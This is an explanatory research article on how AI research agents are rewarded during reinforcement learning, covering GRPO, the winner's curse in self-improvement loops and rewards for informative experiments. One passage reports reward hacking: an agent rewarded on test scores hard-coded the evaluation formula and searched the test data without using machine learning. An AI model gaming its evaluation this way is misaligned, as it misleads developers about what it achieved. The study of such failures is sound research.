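# Rewarding informative experiments rather than favourable results when training AI research agents

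## What are research agents rewarded for now, and what is the alternative?

An AI research agent is a language model that proposes, runs and interprets experiments over many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a terminal. Most of the work these agents have done so far is in machine learning, such as building a classifier for a data set, speeding up the training of a small language model, or finding out why a large training run went wrong. The first research agents were general-purpose models with a good prompt. More recently, several groups have trained models to do research using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

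The choice of score matters because the model learns to do whatever raises it. Developers usually score the measured result of an experiment, such as a classifier's accuracy or how low the loss went. They could instead score how informative the experiment was, and researchers have begun to try several ways to do this.

### The research loop and how training works on it

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), who developed a training method called World Model RL, describe a loop in which an agent, given a research question, forms an idea, implements the experiment, analyses the outcome and repeats the process. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that runs one version of this loop. One model writes an idea in plain language. A second turns the idea into changes to an existing codebase, sampling ten candidate patches and revising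 those that do not apply. A scheduler finds free graphics processors (GPUs), a worker runs the experiment, and the system returns the measured performance.

Reinforcement learning adds four terms. The *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a rule for choosing the next action based on what has happened so far. An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task, from first action to final answer. It can include dozens of experiments, but in the reinforcement-learning runs of Si and colleagues it was a single idea. The *reward* is the number assigned to an episode, and the *verifier* is the program, model or person that computes it.

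The most common way to turn rewards into learning is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The policy makes a group of $n$ attempts at the same task, the verifier gives each attempt a reward $r_i$, and each attempt then receives an *advantage*, which Yang and colleagues write as its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

Training then makes the actions in attempt $i$ more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of $A_i$. Suppose four attempts score 0.60, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.74. The average is 0.65, so the advantages are −0.05, −0.03, −0.01 and +0.09. Training therefore reinforces the last attempt and discourages the other three. If all four had scored the same, the model would have learned nothing from them. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the group average replaces the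 separate "value network" that older methods train to estimate how well an attempt should go. The full algorithm also limits how far the policy can move in one step.

In this basic form, all the steps in an attempt share one advantage, so training encourages or discourages a careful control run and a careless guess in the same attempt equally.

### What developers reward today

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained a small model (3 billion parameters) on twelve tasks from MLE-Bench, a benchmark of past competitions on the data-science platform Kaggle. They call performance on the held-out test data the natural choice of reward. A program that ran and produced a valid submission earned the grader's score, usually between −1 and 1. A failing program earned −10, plus 0.1 for each stage it got through, such as loading the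 data. Trained this way, the small model beat a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 22% on average. They added the credit for stages partly because an agent rewarded only for test performance had learned a shortcut. On a task that required picking out the phrase that carries a tweet's sentiment, the agent settled on coding the evaluation formula into its own program and searching the test tweets for the best phrase, without using machine learning.

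Si and colleagues used GRPO with a reward equal to the validation accuracy an idea achieved or, in a second environment, one divided by the validation loss. Failed runs received zero. Over 40 rounds of training, the average accuracy rose from 0.253 to 0.343, but the best idea in each round showed no clear upward trend. Because failures count as zero, a model can raise its average by proposing ideas that are easy to implement. Something like this happened in the second environment, where 119 of the 128 ideas in a batch were one of two simple changes by the end of training, up from 51 at the start. Si and colleagues note that effectiveness was the only reward they tried.

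*Frontis-MA1* (2026) scales the same kind of reward up to 5,758 executable tasks. The verifier takes the score of the executed program and rescales it so that scores from different tasks are comparable. The developers then replace GRPO's subtraction with a formula that favours the top of the group, on the grounds that users judge a search by the best program it finds. Leaving out a numerical safeguard, it is

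$$A_i \approx \frac{\exp(\beta r_i)}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\exp(\beta r_j)} - 1$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the top dominates. With $\beta$ at 10 (a value picked here for illustration), the four scores above get advantages of about −0.56, −0.44, −0.29 and +2.28. The push behind the best attempt was 1.8 times the push against the worst under GRPO, and is now about four times. If the 0.74 was partly luck, the luck is amplified too.

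*MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has the most explicit reward scheme, and it rewards each experiment as it finishes instead of waiting for the end of the episode. An error that the model caused earns −1.0, and a run that ends with nothing scorable earns −0.6. A valid submission below the medal threshold of the original Kaggle competition earns −0.4, a bronze or silver medal 1.0, and a gold 2.0. From the second valid submission onward, the verifier adds 0.2 if the score beat the previous one and subtracts 0.2 if it fell. Training uses each reward directly, without comparing rewards within a group, to set how strongly it reinforces or discourages everything the model wrote since the last experiment. *Sage-A1.5* (2026) describes the same scheme.

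Under those rewards, a valid submission that misses a medal and scores lower than its predecessor earns −0.6, the same as no submission. The scheme still works as Du and colleagues intended. On a 22-task subset of MLE-Bench, the base model won medals on 37.9% of tasks. This medal rate rose to 62.1% after training on demonstrations and 72.7% after reinforcement learning. Applying GRPO to whole episodes instead, starting from the same demonstration-trained model, lowered the rate to 56.1%. Removing the ±0.2 term for improvement reduced the scheme's medal rate by six points.

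Developers have good reasons to reward results. The score is objective because a short program compares the submission with hidden labels, and no one has to read the agent's reasoning. It is also close to what developers want, which is a better model. Si and colleagues cite earlier expert reviews in which ideas from language models looked convincing on paper but proved ineffective when human researchers carried them out. Anyone who proposes to reward the plan has to explain why the same thing won't happen again.

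Scoring an agent by its results takes little human judgement but a lot of machine time. In Si and colleagues' experiments, each batch of ideas occupied 256 GPUs in one environment and 1,024 in the other. Yang and colleagues reduced the machine time with World Model RL, in which a language model predicts most of the scores and only about a tenth of the groups need real execution. This cut the training of a 4-billion-parameter agent from 883 GPU-hours to 286. The language model is still predicting a solution's score, though, so the agent is still learning to get good results.

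### A good design can have a bad result

A *design* is the choice of which experiment to run and how. It is made before anyone knows the outcome, so it should be judged by what the experimenter knew at the time. A well-chosen experiment may settle a question even if its result is negative, meaning that it fails to show the hoped-for improvement, and a badly controlled experiment may still produce an excellent result.

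*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Arai, 2026) reports a case of the second kind from a physics laboratory run by language-model agents. The agents' first experiment agreed with the theoretical prediction, but repeated reference measurements showed that the signal had been drifting while they collected data. They treated the result as inconclusive, changed the measurement protocol without relaxing the acceptance criteria, and ran the experiment again. The second run met the criteria and supported the theory. If the agents had been rewarded for agreement with the prediction, they would have earned the full reward after the first run and nothing more for the extra work.

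An evaluator can also grade an experiment's design without running the experiment. *Designing Informative Actions* (2026) defines a design as informative when its possible outcomes would reduce uncertainty about competing mechanisms. The evaluator divides the expected reduction by the experiment's cost and gives zero to any design that exceeds the agent's budget.

### A loss spike with four possible causes

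A small example will make the difference concrete, and the later sections keep returning to it. A team is training a language model. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text, has been falling for days and suddenly jumps. Exactly one of four causes is at work, and the team considers them equally likely, at 25% each:

- the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the model, is too high;
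- a stretch of the training data is bad;
- the numerical precision is too low, so that rounding errors build up;
- the optimiser, the code that turns gradients into updates, has a bug.

The agent can run one of three experiments. It can clip the gradients, which caps the size of the signal used for each update and, in this example, removes the spike whatever the cause. It can halve the learning rate, which removes the spike only if the learning rate caused it. Or it can run a diagnostic test, which narrows down the cause but does not remove the spike. The test recomputes the update just before the spike with slow, high-precision reference code on the same data, then compares the two results. If they match, the remaining possible causes are the learning rate and the data; if they differ, the remaining possible causes are precision and the optimiser.

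| Experiment | Learning rate | Bad data | Precision | Optimiser bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip the gradients | spike gone | spike gone | spike gone | spike gone |
| Halve the learning rate | spike gone | spike stays | spike stays | spike stays |
| Diagnostic test | match | match | mismatch | mismatch |

Real spikes can have two causes at once, and clipping sometimes fails. The example leaves out both complications so that we can work out every reward exactly.

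Suppose the reward is 1 if the spike disappears and 0 otherwise. Clipping gets 1 every time, halving the learning rate gets 1 a quarter of the time, and the diagnostic test always gets 0. But the team could have predicted the result of clipping, so they learn nothing about the cause from running it. The diagnostic test rules out two of the four suspected causes whatever the result.

The test would fare about the same under MLExpert's reward scheme. Run as a separate experiment, it would produce nothing that can be scored and receive a reward of −0.6. But if the agent ran it as a quick shell command on the way to its next experiment, the test would share in that experiment's reward, good or bad. Rewards of this kind can therefore teach a model to diagnose problems when doing so soon leads to a better score, but they give it little reason to when the benefit comes much later or in someone else's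 run.

Clipping is the right choice if the team only needs this one run to finish. But it leaves the bad data or the bug in place, which causes trouble when the next run uses the same data set or code. How much the reward matters depends largely on how often later runs reuse the same data or code.

### Three other things to reward

The first alternative, *information gain*, rewards the agent for how much an experiment reduces uncertainty about a stated unknown, here the cause of the spike. The second, *calibrated prediction*, has the agent state probabilities for the possible results before each run. The verifier then scores those probabilities against the actual result, using a formula that makes honest reporting the best strategy. The third, *correct diagnosis*, rewards the agent for naming the true cause, which the verifier can check if the builder of the training environment planted that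 cause.

Researchers have already applied the first to language models. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) trains on rewards computed from the information that a design yields. None of the three has to replace rewards for results entirely. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) combines expected information gain with a reward for success, arguing that the information term gives feedback on every question the model asks but does not measure whether the inquiry reaches its goal.

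The question has become more pressing because laboratories are handing more of their research to agents. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, though people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the share of tasks of that length that agents finish on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

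Those are a company's figures about itself, and an outside test had less favourable results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent frontier models to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent human-authored paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gains, after using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's own assessment lists research judgement and experiment planning among the things agents still do poorly. These figures don't show that the training reward causes that weakness, but a score on the finished solution grades planning only indirectly.

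## How much of a rewarded improvement can be luck?

In the GRPO example above, training reinforced an attempt that scored 0.74 and discouraged three that scored between 0.60 and 0.64. Each score depends partly on the quality of the attempt and partly on chance, including which items were in the test set, which random seed fixed the network's starting weights, and which of several reasonable ways of writing the code the model happened to pick. If the four attempts were run again with different test items and seeds, their order might change. A reward computed from a single run rises by the same amount whether a higher score comes from luck or from quality.

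### Why the best of several measurements is too high

Suppose a developer tries four changes that make no real difference and tests each one on a handful of items. Some changes will appear to help and others to hurt. If the developer keeps the change with the highest score, that score will be too high on average, because the top change usually got there partly by luck. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse.

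Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, worked out how large the bias is when a system improves itself by keeping whatever scores better. A model proposes $K$ changes to the current version, tests them and the current version on the same $n$ items, and adopts the best change if it beat the current version. They write the measured effect of change $k$ as

$$\hat\Delta_k = \Delta_k + c + \eta_k$$

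The true effect $\Delta_k$ varies across changes with standard deviation $s$. The error $c$ is the same for all $K$ changes because they are all compared with the same current version. If that version scored low by bad luck on these items, every change looks better than it is. The error $\eta_k$ is specific to each change. Its variance is $e^2 = v_{cc}/n$, where $v_{cc}$ is the variance per test item, so it shrinks as the test set grows.

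The shared error $c$ cannot affect which change comes first. Apart from $c$, the measured effects vary with variance $\sigma^2 = s^2 + e^2$, and the best of $K$ beats the average by $\sigma\kappa_K$. Here $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen. Only a fraction $h^2 = s^2/\sigma^2$ of that lead is real, since only that fraction of the variance comes from true differences. The rest is luck, which gives Hu and Tang's Equation 2:

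$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\Delta_{\text{winner}} - \Delta_{\text{winner}}] = (1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K + \mathbb{E}[c]$$

On a fresh test set the last term is zero.

If four changes have no true effect, $s$ and $h^2$ are both zero. A $v_{cc}$ of 0.1 corresponds to two equally accurate versions disagreeing on a fifth of the items. With that value and 16 items, the noise is $\sqrt{0.1/16}$, or 7.9 percentage points. The winner appears to gain 1.03 times that, about 8 points, which is little more than one extra correct answer. With 256 items, it appears to gain about 2 points. The value of 0.1 is near the top of the range that Hu and Tang's measurements imply. At half that value, the apparent gains are about 6 points on 16 items and 1.4 points on 256. Testing more candidates increases the apparent gain, so with sixteen useless changes instead of four, and $v_{cc}$ at 0.1, the winner appears to gain 14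 points on 16 items.

Real differences between the changes reduce the bias but don't remove it. If the true effects vary with a standard deviation of 7 points, the change that scores highest on 16 items beats the average change by about 11 points, of which 5 are real and 6 are luck. With 256 items, the highest scorer leads by 7.5 points, of which 7 are real and 0.5 is luck. Testing on more items therefore also leads to the selection of better changes.

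### What happened when models rewrote their own instructions

Hu and Tang tested the model on loops in which a small language model (Qwen2.5, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters) rewrites its own instruction. The language model receives the current instruction and four of its mistakes, then writes four new versions. The loop scores these on a selection set of $n$ items, which is the same in every round. It keeps the best version if that version scores higher than the current instruction, a rule Hu and Tang call greedy acceptance. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and grade-school mathematics (GSM8K). For each task, Hu and Tang also kept 600 items out of the loop to estimate the true effects.

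In one set of runs, they scored every proposal on those 600 items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, at least on TREC. After that, only 4 to 39% of proposals improved on the current instruction, depending on the setting, and the average proposal lowered the score. When good proposals are this rare, a large share of the high scores on a small test set must come from bad proposals that got lucky.

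They then wrote down hypotheses and ran a second study to test them, using eight random seeds per setting and up to 20 rounds. This table gives the results for greedy acceptance, in percentage points. The true gain is the improvement on the 600 held-out items, and the excess is the loop's own final score minus its held-out accuracy.

| Task and model size | True gain, 16 items | Excess, 16 items | True gain, 256 items | Excess, 256 items |
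|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7B | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77, the 16-item loops recorded an average improvement of 12.5 points on their own items while the instruction got very slightly worse. Noise also reduced real progress on TREC, where the larger set produced clearly better instructions. No such reduction was detectable on GSM8K.

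Equation 2 describes the winner before the loop decides whether to adopt it. The loop then applies a second filter, keeping only changes with a positive measured gain. Allowing for that filter, Hu and Tang's model predicted that changes adopted in the first round on 16 items would look 9.0 points better than they were, and the observed figure was 9.1. The two figures match only on average. In individual settings, which had four to six adopted changes each, the prediction was off by several points in either direction.

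The problem also occurs with better models, because once the easy improvements are gone, nearly all of the gain measured on a small test set is luck. Hu and Tang started a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from an instruction that was already competent. Its loops showed gains of 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77 when measured on 16 items, but the true changes were −1.5 and 0.2.

Hu and Tang tried three ways of requiring stronger evidence before adopting a change. The first required an improvement that was statistically significant at the 5% level. The second chose the winner on half of the items and adopted it only if it also won on the other half. The third used a pilot run to estimate how large true effects usually are, shrank the measured gains accordingly, and adopted the best change if its shrunken gain was still positive.

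None of them beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, the pilot-based rule ended 2.1 points below greedy and the split-half rule 1.6 points below, though neither difference was statistically clear. The significance test was so strict that it adopted only three changes in 32 runs, and it lost 7 to 12 points of true gain on TREC. The pilot-based rule did improve single decisions on fresh items, by an average of 0.77 points over greedy. Hu and Tang suggest that reusing items in itself makes greedy acceptance stricter, because a change adopted by luck keeps its inflated score on those items and the next candidate has to beat that score. They did not isolate this mechanism, but it is consistent with their finding that later adoptions overstated their gains less than the model predicted.

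### What gradient training averages out

Hu and Tang's loops edit text and never update a model's weights, so any argument for extending their result to reinforcement learning must rest on the mathematics, and only part of the result applies there.

Suppose attempt $i$ has true quality $q_i$ and reward $r_i = q_i + \varepsilon_i$, where the noise $\varepsilon_i$ averages zero whatever the attempt contains. GRPO in its basic form subtracts the group's average reward, so the noise averages zero in the advantage as well:

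$$\mathbb{E}[A_i] = q_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} q_j$$

Reinforcement learning rewards a lucky attempt too much and an unlucky one too little, but these errors average out over many attempts of the same kind. Noise of 8 points per attempt falls to 0.8 points when averaged over 100 attempts. A keep-if-better loop does not average out the errors, because it discards the losers and makes the winner the new standard after a single comparison. The 13 to 20 points are therefore not a measure of the error to expect in a policy trained by reinforcement learning, where this kind of noise mainly slows learning.

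Luck does not average out across episodes if every episode uses the same test items. An approach that happens to suit those items will score well every time it is tried, so its rewards during training are indistinguishable from those of a good approach. More episodes reinforce the error. Changing the random seed each episode is harmless by comparison, because the resulting luck raises the score in some episodes and lowers it in others.

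Luck also fails to average out when the reward is a curved or stepped function of the score. The *Frontis-MA1* formula raises $e$ to the power of $\beta$ times the score, so a lucky error adds more than an unlucky error of the same size takes away. Suppose an attempt is exactly as good as the rest of its group, but its score has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 while the others are measured exactly. With $\beta$ at 10, its average advantage is about +0.38 instead of zero. Medal thresholds can have a similar effect. Under MLExpert's basic rewards, a program that always lands just below the medal line earns −0.4 every time, while a more erratic program that crosses the line in 40% of runs, without reaching gold, earns 0.16 on average. Rewards like these can train a policy to use erratic methods, however long the training lasts.

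Finally, averaging reduces the effect of luck only for behaviour that recurs. If a policy tries "train for longer" hundreds of times, the average score becomes an accurate estimate of how well that works. But an unusual idea may come up only once, and if it scores well by luck, training reinforces it based on that one score and corrects the error only if the policy tries something similar again. When developers pick the best idea or checkpoint at the end of training, they are also choosing the maximum of many noisy scores, so Equation 2 applies in full.

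### One idea, many programs

Some of the luck comes from how an idea is coded. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how much an idea's score depends on its implementation. They wrote each idea as a short specification, such as "whiten the features before training", and had language-model agents implement it many times independently. They collected 3,048 attempts on 31 tabular classification tasks.

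In the largest group of tasks, the accuracy of faithful implementations of the same idea had a standard deviation of about one percentage point. In a typical example, twelve programs that implemented the whitening idea on a data set of handwritten digits scored between 86.25% and 87.50% on the same 160 test items, a difference of two items. Many of the improvements that research agents report on such tasks are also small.

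Ning and colleagues then imitated a research agent by implementing each idea five times, choosing the idea with the best average, and keeping its highest-scoring program. On new data, that program beat the baseline by 0.48 points when agents worked under tight limits and by 0.80 when they could edit freely. Fresh implementations of the same ideas gained only 0.10 and 0.35, so more than half of the gain came from the particular program rather than the idea. The differences of 0.38 and 0.45 points include losses from fresh programs that failed to run. A few tasks also account for much of the differences, which were about 0.03 and 0.02 on the median task.

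Among programs that implemented the same idea, those that did better on one split of the data also tended to do better on another, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.68. Their advantage is therefore a real benefit to someone who plans to reuse the code, but it is luck as far as the idea is concerned, and it misleads someone who concludes that the idea is good and builds the next ten experiments on it. This matters for training because the reward may go to a model that didn't produce the improvement. In Si and colleagues' system, for example, the reward for the model that proposes an idea also depends on how well the model that codes it happens to do.

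Ning and colleagues also compared choosing between ideas by one implementation with choosing by the average of five, and choosing by the best of three with choosing by the average of three. Their four main tests, fixed before the final evaluation, found no clear advantage for any method. On many tasks the methods showed no difference, so the tests had little data that could reveal an advantage. The study shows that implementations vary and that selecting code by its score makes the idea behind it look better than it is, but not that this variation often makes an agent pick the wrong idea.

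### What the remedies cost

Repeating a run with new random seeds is the most familiar remedy for lucky results. Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, built it into an agent that trains controllers for simulated spacecraft. They ran an unchanged baseline with ten seeds to measure the noise. After the agent's search, they reran its leading configurations with ten fresh seeds each and accepted a result only if its new average beat the baseline by at least two standard deviations of that noise.

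Improvements over the baseline easily passed the margin on both problems, at 15 and 5.2 standard deviations, but the reruns changed which configuration came out best on each. On a docking problem, where lower scores are better, the agent's best single run scored 0.33. With fresh seeds, the same configuration averaged 0.61, while a larger network averaged 0.38 and became the new best. The search used 23 experiments, and measuring the noise and rechecking two candidates took 30 more. Because the margin compares the final result with the baseline, passing it can show that the agent improved on its starting point, but not that the last ten changes contributed.

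That is affordable once, at the end of a project. Applied to every attempt in a reinforcement-learning run, ten seeds would multiply the cost of execution by ten and reduce seed noise by a factor of about three. The money may be better spent on more attempts. For an idea with $J$ programs and $S$ seeds per program, Ning and colleagues write the variance of its average score as

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{JS}$$

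where $\sigma_M$ is the variation between programs and $\sigma_R$ the variation between seeds. Extra seeds reduce only the second term, while extra programs reduce both. On their tasks most programs scored exactly the same with all three seeds. A second seed was worth buying only if writing a program cost about 10 to 13 times as much as running it once more, and the measured ratio was about 3 to 4. Training a large neural network costs far more per run than these small classifiers do, but that also makes each extra seed more expensive.

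Using a margin requires no extra runs, but it rejects real improvements that are smaller than the margin. How much improvement is lost depends on the design. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) let a language model revise a classifier for forest types over 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals per round, reusing the same 2,000 test items throughout. Over 30 runs, always adopting the best-scoring proposal led to 75 adoptions, almost a fifth of the total, that brought no true improvement. A strict correction that divided the allowed error equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons made no false adoptions, but ended with a true gain of 2.35 points instead of 7.04.

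Their own method, REUSE, also made no false adoptions and still gained 7.02 points. It tells the proposing model only which change it adopted, if any, and never the scores. Later proposals can then depend on the test items only through the record of past decisions, and the method can count every record that was possible. If the loop has made $p$ adoptions before round $t$, with $K$ proposals per round, the number of possible records is

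$$N = K^p \cdot \frac{(t-1)!}{p!\,(t-1-p)!}$$

Each record leads to $K$ comparisons in the new round. REUSE sets aside part of the total error allowance for that stage and divides it equally among the $N \times K$ comparisons. This part shrinks as rounds and adoptions accumulate. In the first round it is a quarter of the total, so with eight proposals each comparison gets 1/32 of the total, compared with 1/1,600 under the equal split. This larger share is probably why REUSE kept the large early gains that the stricter correction missed.

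Here, with 2,000 items and one fairly easy data set, the false adoptions did almost no damage to the final classifier, and the best-scoring rule overstated its total gain by only 0.43 points. REUSE is also hard to transfer to current reinforcement learning, because its guarantee depends on withholding the scores and GRPO feeds a number back to the policy after every attempt.

Fresh test items address the error that seeds and extra episodes do not remove. Hu and Tang found that scoring only the first and last instruction on 64 unused items removed the average bias from a loop's reported gain. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a 16-item loop uses to score its candidates. A single estimate was still off by about 6 points, as much as a typical true gain, and resolving gains of a few points would take several hundred items. The check corrects the reported gain, but it comes too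 late to change which instructions the loop adopted.

Drawing new items for every comparison would act earlier. Hu and Tang tried this once, in a small exploratory test with three seeds, and the loop adopted twice as many changes but ended with a smaller true gain, 14.4 points against 21.3. This makes sense for a loop that keeps any change that scores better, because each new draw gives a harmful proposal another chance to score well by luck. Gradient training should benefit more, since errors that change from one episode to the next can cancel. But none of these studies tested that, and a research task with a few thousand labelled examples soon runs out of new ones.

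A training environment that used all of these remedies would reward luck less, but it would still reward only good results. In the loss-spike example, which has no measurement noise, the diagnostic test earns 0 however often the agent repeats it. Under MLExpert's scheme, checking for luck can even lose reward, because the scheme penalises scoring below the previous submission. If an agent repeats an unusually good run with a new seed to see whether the gain was real, the second score will probably be lower, and training will discourage the agent from checking again.

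## What happens to a good experiment that gives a bad result?

The winner's curse over-rewards lucky experiments, but a well-designed experiment with a negative result gets too little reward. Using more seeds or test items won't fix this, because the low score is accurate.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a task and each attempt consists of one experiment. One attempt finds an improvement and earns +0.3. Two change nothing and earn 0. The fourth is a diagnostic experiment like the one for the loss spike. It halves the list of suspected causes but leaves nothing to score, so the verifier gives it −0.5. The original version of GRPO subtracts the group's average $\bar r$ from each reward, as the basic form does, and then divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_r$:

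$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here the average is −0.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.29, so the advantages are about +1.22, +0.17, +0.17 and −1.57. Training therefore discourages the diagnostic experiment more strongly than it encourages any of the other attempts. It mildly encourages the two attempts that taught nothing, because the penalty pulls the average below zero.

Removing the penalty, so that the diagnostic experiment earns 0, changes the advantages to +1.73 for the improvement and −0.58 for each of the other three runs. Training still discourages the diagnostic experiment, exactly as much as the two uninformative runs. For training to encourage it, it would have to earn more than 0.1, the average of the other three rewards. Making all the rewards smaller doesn't change the advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale. As training makes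 diagnostic experiments rarer, the model also gets fewer chances to find a task where one would have helped.

### Training on one idea at a time

When Si and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning to propose research ideas, each episode consisted of a single idea, so the model could not use what it learned from one experiment to make a better decision later in the same episode. They trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight language model, to improve the code for two tasks. The first was training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems, and the second was training a small GPT-2 model for 25 minutes. Before any changes, the code for the first task produced a model with 48.0% accuracy, and the code for the second produced one with a loss of 3.255.

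Training raised the average reward but not the reward of the best idea in each round. On the mathematics problem, the final average of 34.3% was well below what the unmodified code achieved. On the GPT-2 problem, where the reward is one divided by the loss, the average rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds, but the unmodified code would have earned 0.307.

A drop in failed runs, which count as zero, probably explains much of the rise in the average. If every GPT-2 idea that ran had matched the unmodified code, the increase in the share that ran, from 63% to 80%, would account for the entire rise. Real ideas vary in quality, but this illustration shows that the average can rise this much without any idea getting better.

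Claude Opus 4.5's best recipe in a separate evolutionary search had a loss of 3.141, which would earn a reward of 0.318. Going from a crash to the unmodified code therefore raises the reward by 0.307, while going from the unmodified code to that recipe raises it by only 0.011, about 27 times less. A model trained on these rewards has far more to gain from avoiding failures than from finding improvements.

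The two ideas that came to dominate the GPT-2 runs were easy to code. One replaced GPT-2's normalisation layers with an older kind, and the other averaged the weights of successive checkpoints. The model proposing the ideas also wrote much shorter reasoning as its training went on. In the first 20 rounds, ideas with the longest reasoning ran successfully less often than ideas with the shortest, and Si and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning led to more complex ideas.

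Three attempted fixes on the mathematics problem showed no clear gains, so each was stopped early. A bonus for longer output kept the reasoning from getting shorter, but the total reward stopped rising. A penalty for repeating the previous round's ideas kept the ideas varied but did not make them much better. Showing the model ideas from the previous round and their results made no significant difference.

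These runs are good evidence that rewarding measured performance can push a model towards safe ideas, but weaker evidence about informative negative results. The zeros went to code that failed to run, which usually teaches little about the idea behind it, and no one rated the ideas by how much their results would teach. Training may have eliminated informative experiments, or only experiments whose code was likely to fail.

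*REI* (2026), on generating ideas for recommender systems, reports a similar loss of variety. Standard reinforcement learning amplified the model's existing preferences and concentrated its proposals on a few families of methods. The paper suggests a cause closer to the diagnostic example. Changing the loss formula quickly improves the measured score, so a verifier readily rewards it, whereas modelling several interests per user may bring a smaller gain at first but more after further work. The larger later gain is a conjecture, though, and scoring a model on one step at a time cannot test it.

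### The case for waiting until the end

The argument for result-based rewards is strong in longer episodes, where the agent can run several experiments and the verifier scores only the final outcome. A diagnostic test then needs no reward of its own. If it leads to a better fix, the whole attempt scores higher, and GRPO reinforces every step in it, including the test. Developers don't have to measure information, because only useful information raises the final score.

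A theorem supports this. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that uses it, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, restates the proof and traces similar arguments back to Hosiasson in 1931 and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. An agent has to choose an act $A_j$ without knowing which hypothesis $H_i$ is true, and $u_{ij}$ is the utility of that act if $H_i$ holds. If it chooses now, it can expect

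$$\max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

If it first runs a free experiment with possible results $E_k$, updates its probabilities and then picks the best act for the result it got, it can expect

$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_j \sum_i P(H_i \mid E_k)\,u_{ij}$$

The expected value of choosing an action after seeing an experiment's result is at least as high as that of choosing without it, because the agent can always ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway. The two values are equal only if the same action is best whatever the experiment shows.

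Suppose a fault has two equally likely causes, each with its own fix. The right fix earns 10 points, the wrong one earns nothing, and running a test that identifies the cause deducts 1 point. An agent that picks a fix without testing scores 5 points on average. An agent that tests first and applies the matching fix scores 9, because knowing the cause adds 5 points to its expected score, before the 1-point deduction.

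GRPO can learn to test first from final scores alone, although luck makes the signal noisy. Suppose that in a group of four attempts, two test first and score 9 each, while two guess and score 10 and 0. The average is 7, so the advantages in the basic form are +2, +2, +3 and −7, and the lucky guess is reinforced most. But over many groups, guessing averages 5 points and testing averages 9, so training will eventually favour testing.

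This works only if the benefit arrives before the episode ends. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, cite a 2016 chemistry study in which researchers trained a machine-learning model on unpublished failed syntheses. The conditions it proposed for making new vanadium selenite compounds did better than those proposed by experienced chemists. The failed reactions became useful in a later project, so if an agent had run them in a reinforcement-learning episode, its final score would not have included that benefit.

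The theorem also describes an ideal agent. Bradley and Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as a range of probabilities instead of a single one, under the plausible existing theories of how such agents should decide. Language models may not meet a more basic assumption, that the agent uses what it learns.

### When the agent ignores the answer

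An agent that pays for the test and then picks a fix at random can expect 4 points, one less than if it had never tested. Most agents will fall somewhere between this and perfect use. Suppose an agent tests in a share $p$ of its attempts, acts on the result with probability $u$ and otherwise guesses. If the test costs $c$, its average score is

$$V = 5 + p\,(5u - c)$$

Testing raises the score only if $u$ is greater than $c/5$. The agent therefore has to act on more than a fifth of its results when $c$ is 1, and more than three fifths when $c$ is 3. When $c$ is 1, an agent that acts on a tenth of its results gets 4.5 points if it tests and 5 if it doesn't, so training discourages testing. The reward is correct for this agent as it is now, but an agent that always acted on its results would gain 4 points from the same test.

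Training could instead teach the agent to use its results, which would raise $u$. This may be slow because, in the formula, a small increase in $u$ raises the average score by $5p$ times that increase, so an agent that rarely tests gains little from getting better at using tests. The agent stops testing because it ignores the results, and then gets little practice at using them.

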